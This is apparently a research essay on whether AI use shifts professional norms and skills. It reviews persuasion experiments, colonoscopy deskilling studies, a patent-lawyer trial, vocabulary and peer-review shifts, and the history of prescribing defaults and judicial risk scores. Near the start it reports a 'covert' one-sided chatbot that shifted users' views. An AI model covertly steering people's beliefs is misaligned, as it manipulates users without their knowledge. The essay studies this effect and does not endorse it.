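The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, but the overall pattern is still informative. The shift faded over weeks, far more slowly than the shift in values did after a non-directive chat.

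The change in one of the five answers lasted especially long. People who had used the one-sided chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of that difference remained eight weeks later. Their own view of whether social media does more good than harm had changed less and soon returned to normal. The lasting difference could easily be a chance pattern in one question. If it is real, it matters for norms, which depend partly on what people think their colleagues or experts believe.

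### A simple model of repeated exposure

Even an effect that fades can build up if new exposures arrive before the old ones have worn off. Suppose that each week of AI use adds a shift of d, and that a share r of any existing shift survives to the following week. If s(t) is the total shift after t weeks, then

s(t+1) = r s(t) + d

Starting from no shift, a person has moved by d after one week, by d + rd after two, and by d + rd + r²d after three. The total keeps rising, but by less each time. It levels off when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, at

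s = d / (1 − r)

The social media experiment gives a rough value for r. The shift fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks, so r³ = 0.101/0.168 = 0.60 and r is about 0.84. The total would then level off near 6.4 times one week's dose, reaching about three quarters of that level in eight weeks. If the exposure stopped, half of the accumulated shift would fade in about four weeks. Fitting one rate to all seven surveys gives a similar r of about 0.86 and a limit of about seven doses.

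Both figures are very uncertain. Given the margin of error in the first three weeks' decline, r could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 1. At r = 1, nothing fades and the total never levels off. The last survey makes r = 1 unlikely but is still compatible with an r of about 0.945. The table shows how the total shift, measured in weekly doses, depends on r.

| Share surviving each week (r) | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 26 weeks | Eventual limit |
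|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.844 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.945 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 14.0 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 26 | None |

After eight weeks, even the second and third rows are fairly close together. An experiment would have to run for about six months to distinguish them easily.

Another assumption in the model is that every shift fades at a constant rate. In the side experiment, the shift dropped quickly and then barely changed between the fifth and eighth weeks. Perhaps most of each shift disappears early and a small part is permanent. In that case, the permanent parts would add up without limit. The low final estimate counts against this, but it comes from only one noisy survey.

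The assumption that every week adds the same amount is more doubtful. If a person had a weekly conversation as persuasive as the one about basic income, the model implies that her views would eventually shift by 0.36 × 6.4 = 2.3 standard deviations. That would take someone with average views past almost 99% of the population, which is hard to believe. Arguments presumably lose force as people hear them again or come to agree with them.

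For a default, it may be more realistic to assume that the weekly shift depends on how far the person still is from the AI's position. If A is the distance between her original habit and the default, and the AI closes a share k of the remaining gap each week, then

s(t+1) = r s(t) + k(A − s(t))

and she settles at a shift of kA / (1 − r + k). Suppose that a doctor would naturally write 8 hedges per note, and the AI's drafts contain 4. If the drafts close 10% of the gap each week and r is 0.844, she ends up 39% of the way to the AI's style, at about 6.4 hedges per note. In this version she never overshoots the default, however long she uses it. The 10% is invented, and measuring it would require testing the same doctors unaided at several points.

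### Would professionals shift more or less?

Professionals see AI-generated defaults far more often than Velez's participants saw the argument about basic income. The chatbot could make the argument only when there was a suitable opening, which happened in about 3.4% of conversations. A doctor who uses an ambient documentation system with 20 patients a day could see more drafts in one morning than most participants saw arguments in eight weeks.

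Frequent exposure also leaves less time for the shift to fade. If 84% of a shift remains after a week, about 98% remains after a day. With daily exposure, the total shift would then level off at about 42 times the effect of a single exposure, compared with 6.4 times for equal weekly exposures. But the thousandth draft surely has less effect than the first, and greater exposure to the argument about basic income did not persuade people more.

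Professionals may also have less freedom to stop using a chatbot they find biased. Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A member of the public can switch to another chatbot, but a doctor usually has to use the system her hospital has bought. The changes may also fade more slowly at work if her colleagues' notes come from the same system and no longer remind her of the old standard.

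However, the largest and most durable effects came from conversations in which an AI gave people reasons to change their minds, and a draft usually doesn't include such reasons. A note with the words "has pneumonia" gives the doctor no reason to think that writing "likely" was a bad habit. The non-directive chats are arguably closer to ordinary professional tools, and their effect did not carry over to the next task. But participants had only one such chat, so we can't infer from the experiment what hundreds would do.

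Professionals also start with more settled views about their work than most people have about basic income, which probably makes them somewhat harder to sway. The open conversation had a somewhat weaker effect on people with stronger initial opinions, although this result depended on how Velez and colleagues analysed the data. The covert version's small effect did not vary with the strength of people's opinions. But an opinion formed from news reports is very different from a standard that someone has practised for 20 years, so we can't infer much about an experienced radiologist from either result.

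Feedback might help people correct a shift before it builds up. A surgeon whose patients develop complications, or a lawyer whose argument fails in court, has a reason to reconsider. However, the evidence that feedback improves judgement in such settings is weak. Medical students who received feedback along with AI advice later judged cases differently, but not clearly better. In the misinformation study, the chatbot told people which answers were right in every session, yet they were no better at spotting fakes when they returned. But they discussed only four items at a time, and a working radiologist could learn much more from years of biopsy results.

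Settled views can also preserve mistakes. Corbett and Tangen cite surveys in which more than 90% of teachers endorsed "learning styles", the idea that students learn best when teaching matches their preferred style, despite extensive research that found no benefit. For many of those teachers, years of classroom experience had evidently not corrected the belief. A profession with firm habits may be slow to adopt an AI's way of working, but if it does, those habits could also make the change hard to reverse.

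## What has changed among professionals after months or years of AI use?

Experiments that last a few weeks can't show how long-term AI use changes a doctor's work. Records of professionals who use AI in their jobs provide better evidence. The best-known study suggests that experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after three months of working with it. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline, and a trial with patent lawyers found that some of them improved. All of these studies measured performance, so they provide little evidence about what professionals consider acceptable.

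### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible polyps on the live video.

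Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software was automatically switched on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

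| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in all four clinics, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Budzyń and two co-authors are more cautious, calling the work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to critics.

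### Busier clinics and different patients

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, and other things besides AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

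Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor inspects the bowel while drawing the camera out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an independent review of the study, Margaret Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap. She also notes that it is unclear whether the clinics used random assignment for all of the later patients examined without AI.

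The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. If 40% of patients had adenomas in the first period, the doctors found them in 71% of those patients. The later rate of 22.4% could then mean that doctors found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had them, or that they still found them in 71% but only 32% of patients had adenomas.

The recorded differences between the two groups of patients are too small to explain the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Even if the share of older patients had fallen by ten percentage points, the overall rate would have dropped by only about two. The later group also contained more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate by about half a point. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that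 nobody could adjust for.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their detection rate with AI should have been at least as high as their earlier rate without it. Instead it was about three percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if busier clinics or different patients had reduced detection in all colonoscopies, with or without AI. Or the doctors may have become less careful even when using AI, and the software made up for only part of this.

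Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, because the two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This may explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but not the average fall, since nobody had chosen the four clinics for having unusually high rates.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

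| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after they used the AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, therefore looks unlikely for this group, at least on this measure.

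The Norwegian study's result may depend on its measure, however, which ignores small polyps. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI's benefit came mainly from detecting small adenomas, especially those of 5 millimetres or less. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced as before. If they had started to overlook only small adenomas, the Norwegian study could have missed the same change.

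Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so perhaps the harm disappears once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their doctors, patients, software and outcome measures, so comparing them is a poor test of whether the harm fades.

The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found polyps about as often after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. But their later unaided colonoscopies took place an average of 17 months after the earlier ones, and we might have expected doctors in training to improve in that time. Without a similar group that never used AI, we can't tell whether the AI left their skill unchanged or held back their learning. Three of the seven doctors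 also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

The longest study comes from a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, half of them with AI. Doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline. It improved among those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and showed no clear change among the others.

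*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an accompanying editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a modest harm from AI. But a loss as fast and large as the Polish one should have been visible.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest a more worrying reading of the Japanese data, that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas, the most dangerous kind, made up a larger share of the findings without AI than with it.

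The counts in Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) weaken this argument. The reply gives 79 high-grade adenomas without AI (4.6%) and 72 with it (3.0%). These percentages only make sense as shares of all the growths found, roughly 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. High-grade adenomas made up a smaller share with AI because doctors using it found more growths in total. Among equal numbers of patients, the two groups had almost the same number of high-grade adenomas.

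The gap in cancers remains, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. But the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the reply argues that AI should make little difference to whether doctors see them, and attributes the gap to unrecorded differences between patients. Either way, the dispute is about what doctors notice while the AI is running, not how they perform without it.

### Skill, attention or a changed threshold

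Suppose that the Polish decline was real and that AI caused it. The doctors might have become worse at telling adenomas from harmless tissue, looked less carefully, or started to want more evidence before removing a growth. The detection rate can't separate these explanations because it counts only confirmed adenomas. Other records might help:

| Explanation for fewer adenomas | Harmless growths removed | Inspection |
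|---|---|---|
| Worse discrimination | As many or more | About as thorough |
| Less attention | Probably fewer | Shorter or less thorough |
| Stricter threshold | Fewer | About as thorough |
| Fewer patients with adenomas | About as many | About as thorough |

Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation close to reduced attention, in which regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This would fit the laboratory evidence that people give up sooner after AI help. The timing also makes this explanation more plausible than lost skill, because doctors with decades of experience would be unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months.

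Some direct evidence on attention exists, but it comes from doctors while they were using the AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the doctors were waiting for the software's markings instead of searching for polyps. The experiment doesn't show whether this habit continues when the software is off.

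In the Polish data, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before AI and 1.92 after, among patients with at least one. If doctors had become more likely to overlook any given adenoma, they should also have found fewer in patients who had several. The nearly unchanged average fits a change in patients somewhat better than a change in doctors, but its margin of error is about a third of an adenoma in either direction, so both changes remain possible.

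*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), another letter on the study, suggests that doctors may reallocate their skill. When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor practises spotting them less and concentrates on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They say the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening, but the study did not measure how doctors divided their attention or whether they got better at anything else.

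People who rely on automation for many years can lose a skill entirely. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, told Lenharo about accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A profession may also stop expecting its members to have a skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, says he once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because newer techniques can handle many of those complications. By his account, surgeons lost a skill and then revised their view of what a competent surgeon must be able to do. If he is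 right, the standard changed because the alternatives improved, which is a better reason to drop a requirement than habit.

### Patent lawyers after three months

A trial with patent lawyers avoids the main weakness of the colonoscopy studies because it randomly assigned who could use AI. The economist David Autor and colleagues describe the trial in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Of the 133 lawyers, those in the AI group could use a specialised drafting tool for three months. All the lawyers were then asked to review patent drafts without AI.

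Senior lawyers who had used the tool did better on this task than senior lawyers in the control group, but junior lawyers did not improve on average. The result for seniors resembles the one in Japan, where only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved when they worked unaided. Perhaps experienced people can tell which of an AI's suggestions are worth learning from. The trial did not test that explanation, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did not improve in this way.

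The junior result may reflect the difference between finishing a task and learning from it. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. But the trial tested the engineers immediately after a single task, so it is weak evidence about the effects of three months of practice.

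Attrition is the main problem with the patent trial. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every task, a loss of 32%. Randomisation made the original groups comparable, but it can't guarantee that the lawyers who remained were comparable too. Suppose each group began with 20 senior lawyers, of whom ten would score 80 on the review and ten would score 60, so that both groups would average 70. If five of the weaker lawyers dropped out of the AI group because they found the tool a nuisance, its average would rise to 73, even though nobody had learned anything from the AI.

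Dropout could equally have hidden a benefit, for instance if the busiest and most capable AI users left. Comparing dropout rates between the groups would help, but equal rates would not rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

Dividing the lawyers by seniority also leaves small groups. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), lists a planned sample of up to 350 participants, with about twice as many in the AI group as in the control group. If the 91 who finished were split in that ratio and half of each group were senior, the senior comparison would involve about 30 AI users and 15 controls. A few unusually good or bad reviewers could then noticeably change the result.

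The AI group also received training in using the tool well for patent drafting. The lawyers may have learned something about good drafts from that training, so the result reflects the combined effect of the tool and the training.

It is also unclear whether the senior lawyers gained skill or changed their standards. According to the registration, outside experts who did not know which lawyers had used AI would score the work on five qualities, including clarity, technical accuracy and "strategic ambiguity". Strategic ambiguity is a matter of professional convention, since a patent lawyer may word a claim loosely to cover more possible products. If AI users had come to prefer tighter or looser wording, their scores would have risen or fallen depending on the experts' preferences. Separate scores for each quality would be better evidence about norms than the total score is.

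### Words, reviews and code

Records of whole professions cover far more people than these studies, but they usually mix AI's output with people's own. For example, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use in biomedical abstracts from word frequencies. A scientist who picked up "delve" from her reading and typed it herself would add to the estimate, although no AI had touched her abstract. The estimate is good evidence that AI has changed the literature, but it cannot show whether scientists now write differently on their own.

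Speech is more informative than writing because people cannot paste AI text into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, conversational podcasts. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers in the talks were probably reading scripts that AI had helped write. That is less likely in podcasts, so the study is fairly good evidence that people have absorbed some of AI's vocabulary, either directly or from one another.

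Vocabulary is a weak sign of professional norms. A doctor can start saying "meticulous" without changing how sure she wants to be before diagnosing pneumonia. A shift in words that express certainty, such as "likely" or "consistent with", would be more relevant.

Peer review is closer to professional judgement, because reviewers decide whether research is good enough to publish. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at one of these conferences in 2024.

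Latona and colleagues then compared pairs of reviews that gave the same paper different scores. When only one of the two reviews was AI-assisted, it gave the higher score 53.4% of the time. If AI made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. Papers near the acceptance threshold were also 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if at least one of their reviews was AI-assisted.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users were assigned better papers, but the reviewers themselves may still differ. Liang and colleagues found more signs of AI in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those by reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors. Hurried reviewers might give generous scores with or without AI, perhaps because a harsh score takes more effort to justify.

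If AI did raise the scores, it may have done so only in the reviews it helped to write. Testing whether reviewers became more lenient themselves would require comparing the scores they gave without AI before and after they began using it, which the conference data don't allow. But AI could change the profession's practice without changing any reviewer's own standards. If AI-assisted reviews raise the average score, a paper will need a higher score to stand out, and reviewers who don't use AI will have to score more generously or the papers they review will be at a disadvantage.

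In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 19,000 online code repositories linked to scientific papers. In Python code, the share of variable names in snake_case (words joined by underscores, as in `patient_age`) rose from 47% in early 2023 to 51% in early 2025. Language models favour this style, so AI probably contributed to the rise.

However, Python's official style guide recommended snake_case long before language models existed. If AI caused the increase, it moved common practice towards the profession's existing standard. As AI writes more of the world's code, we can infer less from its style about how programmers would write alone. They may still pick up the habit, because someone who adds a few lines to a program normally follows the naming style already there.

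### What professionals consider acceptable

None of these records shows whether professionals approve of what has become common. Surveys ask more directly. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* analyses answers from 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries, who took part in a survey by the journal Nature in May and June 2025. They said how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks:

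| Task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

The rest were neutral or didn't know. A statistical analysis sorted the students into four types. The largest, at 44%, was fairly comfortable with AI for handling literature and less comfortable for the other tasks. Another 34% were uncomfortable with nearly all uses, 16% were comfortable with nearly all, and 7% mostly answered "don't know".

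These answers suggest that many young scientists distinguish between help with reading and help with the work that makes a paper their own. But comfort is an imperfect measure of an injunctive norm. A student may be uncomfortable with AI data analysis because she expects mistakes, but think it proper for a colleague who checks the results. She may also be comfortable with something she knows her supervisor would condemn.

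Kwon (2025), in *Is it OK for AI to write science papers?*, describes another Nature survey, which asked some 5,000 researchers what uses of AI they considered acceptable. About 65% thought it ethically acceptable to use AI to generate text for a paper, but only about 8% said they had used it to write a first draft. Approval can therefore be far more common than use, whereas the usual account is that people form a habit first and then come to accept it. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit using AI, but that probably does not explain the whole gap.

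The PhD survey also found that AI users were more accepting. Students who used AI monthly or yearly had about a third of non-users' odds of being in the broadly uncomfortable group rather than the largest one. Using AI may have made them more comfortable, or students who were already comfortable may have been more willing to use it. A single survey can't show which is true, or whether attitudes are changing. Because the students chose to take part, the percentages may not apply to PhD students in general.

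The study compared students in their first two years, who had started their PhDs when capable AI tools were already available, with students further along, many of whom had started before then. The two groups had similar attitudes, and the study concludes that having AI from the start does not appear to have shaped those attitudes. This is weak evidence against drift, because by 2025 both groups had been exposed to the same tools and debates, so a shift that affected everyone would not show up as a difference between them.

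Surveys of health workers have a similar limit. Lenharo cites one in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry suggests they still value those skills, but it doesn't show whether they now expect less of colleagues than they did before AI.

Nobody appears to have asked the same professionals the same questions about acceptable practice before and after they adopted AI. The five-day chatbot study repeated its questions, but its participants were members of the public talking about personal relationships. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* calls for research that follows the same scientists over time.

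Even such a study would need to cover more than attitudes to AI. The PhD survey covers which tasks scientists are willing to give to a machine, but norm drift could also affect standards that existed before AI, such as how many citations a lawyer should check. And if approval of AI did rise, it might be because the tools had improved. A scientist who objected to AI-written literature summaries in 2023, when models often invented references, might accept them in 2026 because they are more accurate, without having changed her standard for a good summary.

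## How long did earlier defaults and scores shape professional practice?

Generative AI is too new for anyone to have studied its effects on a profession over a decade, but hospitals and courts have used simpler defaults for much longer. Researchers have tracked the number of pills that prescribing software fills in, the risk scores that Kentucky judges see before setting bail, and the sentencing ranges that US federal judges once had to follow. The default pill counts influenced doctors for as long as they stayed on the screen. Kentucky judges largely returned to their earlier pattern of decisions, even though they still saw the scores. Federal judges moved away from the sentencing ranges only slowly after they were free to ignore them.

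### Pill counts in electronic prescribing

When a doctor prescribes an opioid painkiller, the software often fills in the number of tablets, which she can change in seconds. Many US hospitals have lowered that default to reduce addiction and leftover pills.

The best long-term test is a randomised trial in the Bronx, reported in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021). The researchers set the default opioid prescription to 10 tablets at half of 36 clinics and emergency departments. The others kept their existing settings, typically 30 or a blank field. Over 18 months, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at the sites with the new default and from 28% to 36% at the others. After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 percentage points of the rise (95% confidence interval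 6.1 to 9.2). The effect was 2 points larger after the first six months than during them.

The average opioid prescription shrank by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the new default and by 10.4 at the sites without it. A few very large prescriptions distort these averages, and the default's effect, a reduction of about 2 tablets, appears only after adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. Doctors nationwide were becoming more careful with opioids, and much of that change would have been attributed to the software in a simple before-and-after comparison.

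This problem affects the longest follow-up, *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024). A seven-hospital system in Connecticut cut its default from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. The average prescription after surgery fell from the equivalent of 32 tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021, with little change in how many patients needed a refill. But the data begin when the default changed and include no comparison hospitals, and the number of opioid prescriptions statewide fell by 20% over the same years.

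The details suggest that the default wasn't the only cause. Prescriptions for exactly the default amount rose from 14% to 24% of the total, while those below it rose further, from 18% to 35%. A default normally moves both higher and lower choices towards it. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) examines two Philadelphia emergency departments that introduced a 10-tablet default where clinicians had previously typed in a number. Prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 21% to 43%, those for fewer than 10 became rarer, and the average didn't change. The Connecticut surgeons who went below 12 were therefore probably responding to something else, such as a new view in their profession of how many opioids a patient should take home. The default may have contributed to that view, but the Connecticut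 study can't show whether it did.

Interviews at the University of Michigan hint at how defaults could shape practice. Researchers there had cut the default opioid prescription for young people having their tonsils out from 30 doses to 12 without announcing it, and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29% relative to a control group. For *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (2023), Chua, Thorne and colleagues then interviewed 16 of the surgeons. None had noticed the change, and several who had prescribed 12 doses wrongly believed it had not affected them. Some said they took a default as a sign of the appropriate amount. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said one trainee, referring to the hospital's software. A senior surgeon thought defaults guided busy trainees but did not influence their own prescribing.

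Telling people about a default doesn't seem to cancel its effect. A San Francisco emergency department announced by email and in staff meetings that it was cutting its default opioid prescription from 20 tablets to 12, and the average prescription still fell from 14 tablets to 12, according to Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*. Physicians changed less than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but they already averaged 12.2 tablets beforehand, so the smaller change doesn't necessarily mean they had firmer habits.

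### What happened when hospitals removed a default

A default that lasts five years may have changed doctors' habits, or it may just have saved them a few keystrokes each time. Removing the default helps to distinguish the two.

In the clearest reversal, doctors mostly stopped ordering a blood test once software stopped selecting it by default. *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, 2015) describes a hospital that wanted more doctors to check a patient's platelet count after a platelet transfusion. Doctors ordered the test after 7.0% of transfusions when they had to tick a box, and after 59.4% when the software ticked it for them. When the hospital went back to the empty box, the rate fell to 7.5%. This suggests that months of ordering the test had not persuaded doctors that it was good practice.

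Prescribers follow a default up as well as down. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) describes an experiment by Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues in two Californian emergency departments. For each four-week block, the default number of opioid tablets was randomly set to 5, 10, 15 or blank. Each additional tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, or 0.08 after adjustment for other factors. If each default had left a strong habit, prescribers could hardly have followed the changes. A weak habit is possible, and would have made the default's effect look smaller than it was.

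Removing a pill default has had less clear-cut results than reversing the platelet test. A Wisconsin emergency department deleted its 20-tablet default in January 2014 without telling anyone. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23% in the following ten months, though 20 remained the most common choice. This might be carry-over from the old default, but doctors might have favoured 20 anyway because it is a round number, and the study has no data from before the default existed.

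In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) compared how groups of prescribers responded when a Memphis hospital removed the same default in 2018. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4 over the next four months. Fully trained surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but surgical trainees and the surgical department's nurse practitioners and physician assistants hardly changed theirs.

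Lord and colleagues suspect that the old default had shaped these prescribers' habits, since the senior surgeons would have been treating similar patients. This is about the closest thing in the prescribing literature to a default that kept influencing people who had trained under it after it was removed. But trainees in emergency medicine, who had seen the same default on screen, also cut their prescriptions by five tablets, so being new alone doesn't explain why the surgical trainees stayed at 20. The surgical trainees may have had a departmental rule of thumb, or fewer reminders that the default had gone.

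Delgado and colleagues cite another case, in which doctors prescribed more after a hospital removed a default of 15. So a default can keep prescriptions smaller than doctors would otherwise choose, and doctors may return to the larger amount once it is removed.

### Risk scores in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant can go home before trial and whether he must put up money first. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the state has used some kind of algorithm to inform this decision since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011. The new law made release without money bail the presumption for defendants scored as low or moderate risk. Judges who wanted bail from these defendants had to give a reason, but it could be brief.

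The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects by tracking judges' decisions from before the law to several years after it. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. But by the start of 2016, more than half the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet.

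The initial jump is good evidence that the law changed decisions, because few other things could have altered bail so abruptly across a whole state. The cause of the decline is less clear. Stevenson's long-run figures compare Kentucky with its own past, so a more serious caseload by 2016 could explain the decline, as could the state's switch to a different risk score in 2013. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with steady drift. In the simple model of repeated exposure, a person's shift can level off but never reverses while she keeps using the tool, whereas Kentucky's judges moved back toward their earlier practice while still receiving a score with every case.

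The recommendations, rather than the information in the scores, probably changed judges' decisions. Judges received the same risk predictions before and after the change in 2011, but the recommendations attached to those predictions changed. Using this difference, the economist Alex Albright found that the recommendations had an effect of their own. Albright suggests that they gave judges cover. A judge may face public blame if someone she releases commits a violent crime, and she can point to the recommendation in her defence. She isn't blamed for jailing defendants unnecessarily, because nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

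If that is right, the lenient default always conflicted with a strong incentive. Most judges also never adopted it as their usual practice. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a report on Kentucky and Virginia, found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Many Virginia judges also disregarded the recommendations of a sentencing risk score adopted statewide in 2002.

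Habit may not be the only reason. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) consider whether Virginia's judges sent low-risk offenders to jail because their areas lacked treatment programmes. A default can't last if the option it recommends isn't available. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another such score, criticises researchers for often assuming, without evidence, that officials will follow predictive tools uncritically. The evidence from Kentucky supports this criticism, at least for experienced people who think following the tool would mean taking a risk.

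Judges saw a score for all these decisions, so the part of the increase that lasted until 2016 could reflect a new norm, or it could mean that judges still found it easier to accept the presumption than to explain why they had rejected it.

### Federal sentencing after 2005

Federal sentencing guidelines remained the default after judges were no longer required to follow them. From 1987, the guidelines gave judges a sentencing range in months for each combination of offence and criminal record. A judge could leave the range only if the case had a feature that the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, had not adequately considered. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* notes that courts took this to require an extremely strong justification.

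In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the ranges in the federal sentencing guidelines were advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range and consider it before choosing a sentence. Further rulings in 2007 required appeal courts to defer to the sentencing judge and allowed judges to reject the Sentencing Commission's policy choices. The Court expected Congress to design a replacement. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, a retrospective written about twenty years later, observes that Congress never did.

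The Commission's statistics show that judges moved away from the ranges gradually after the ruling. About 70% of sentences fell within the ranges shortly before it, about 62% in the year after, and about 54% by 2011. Many of the sentences outside the ranges were below them because prosecutors had asked for leniency, often for defendants who had helped them.

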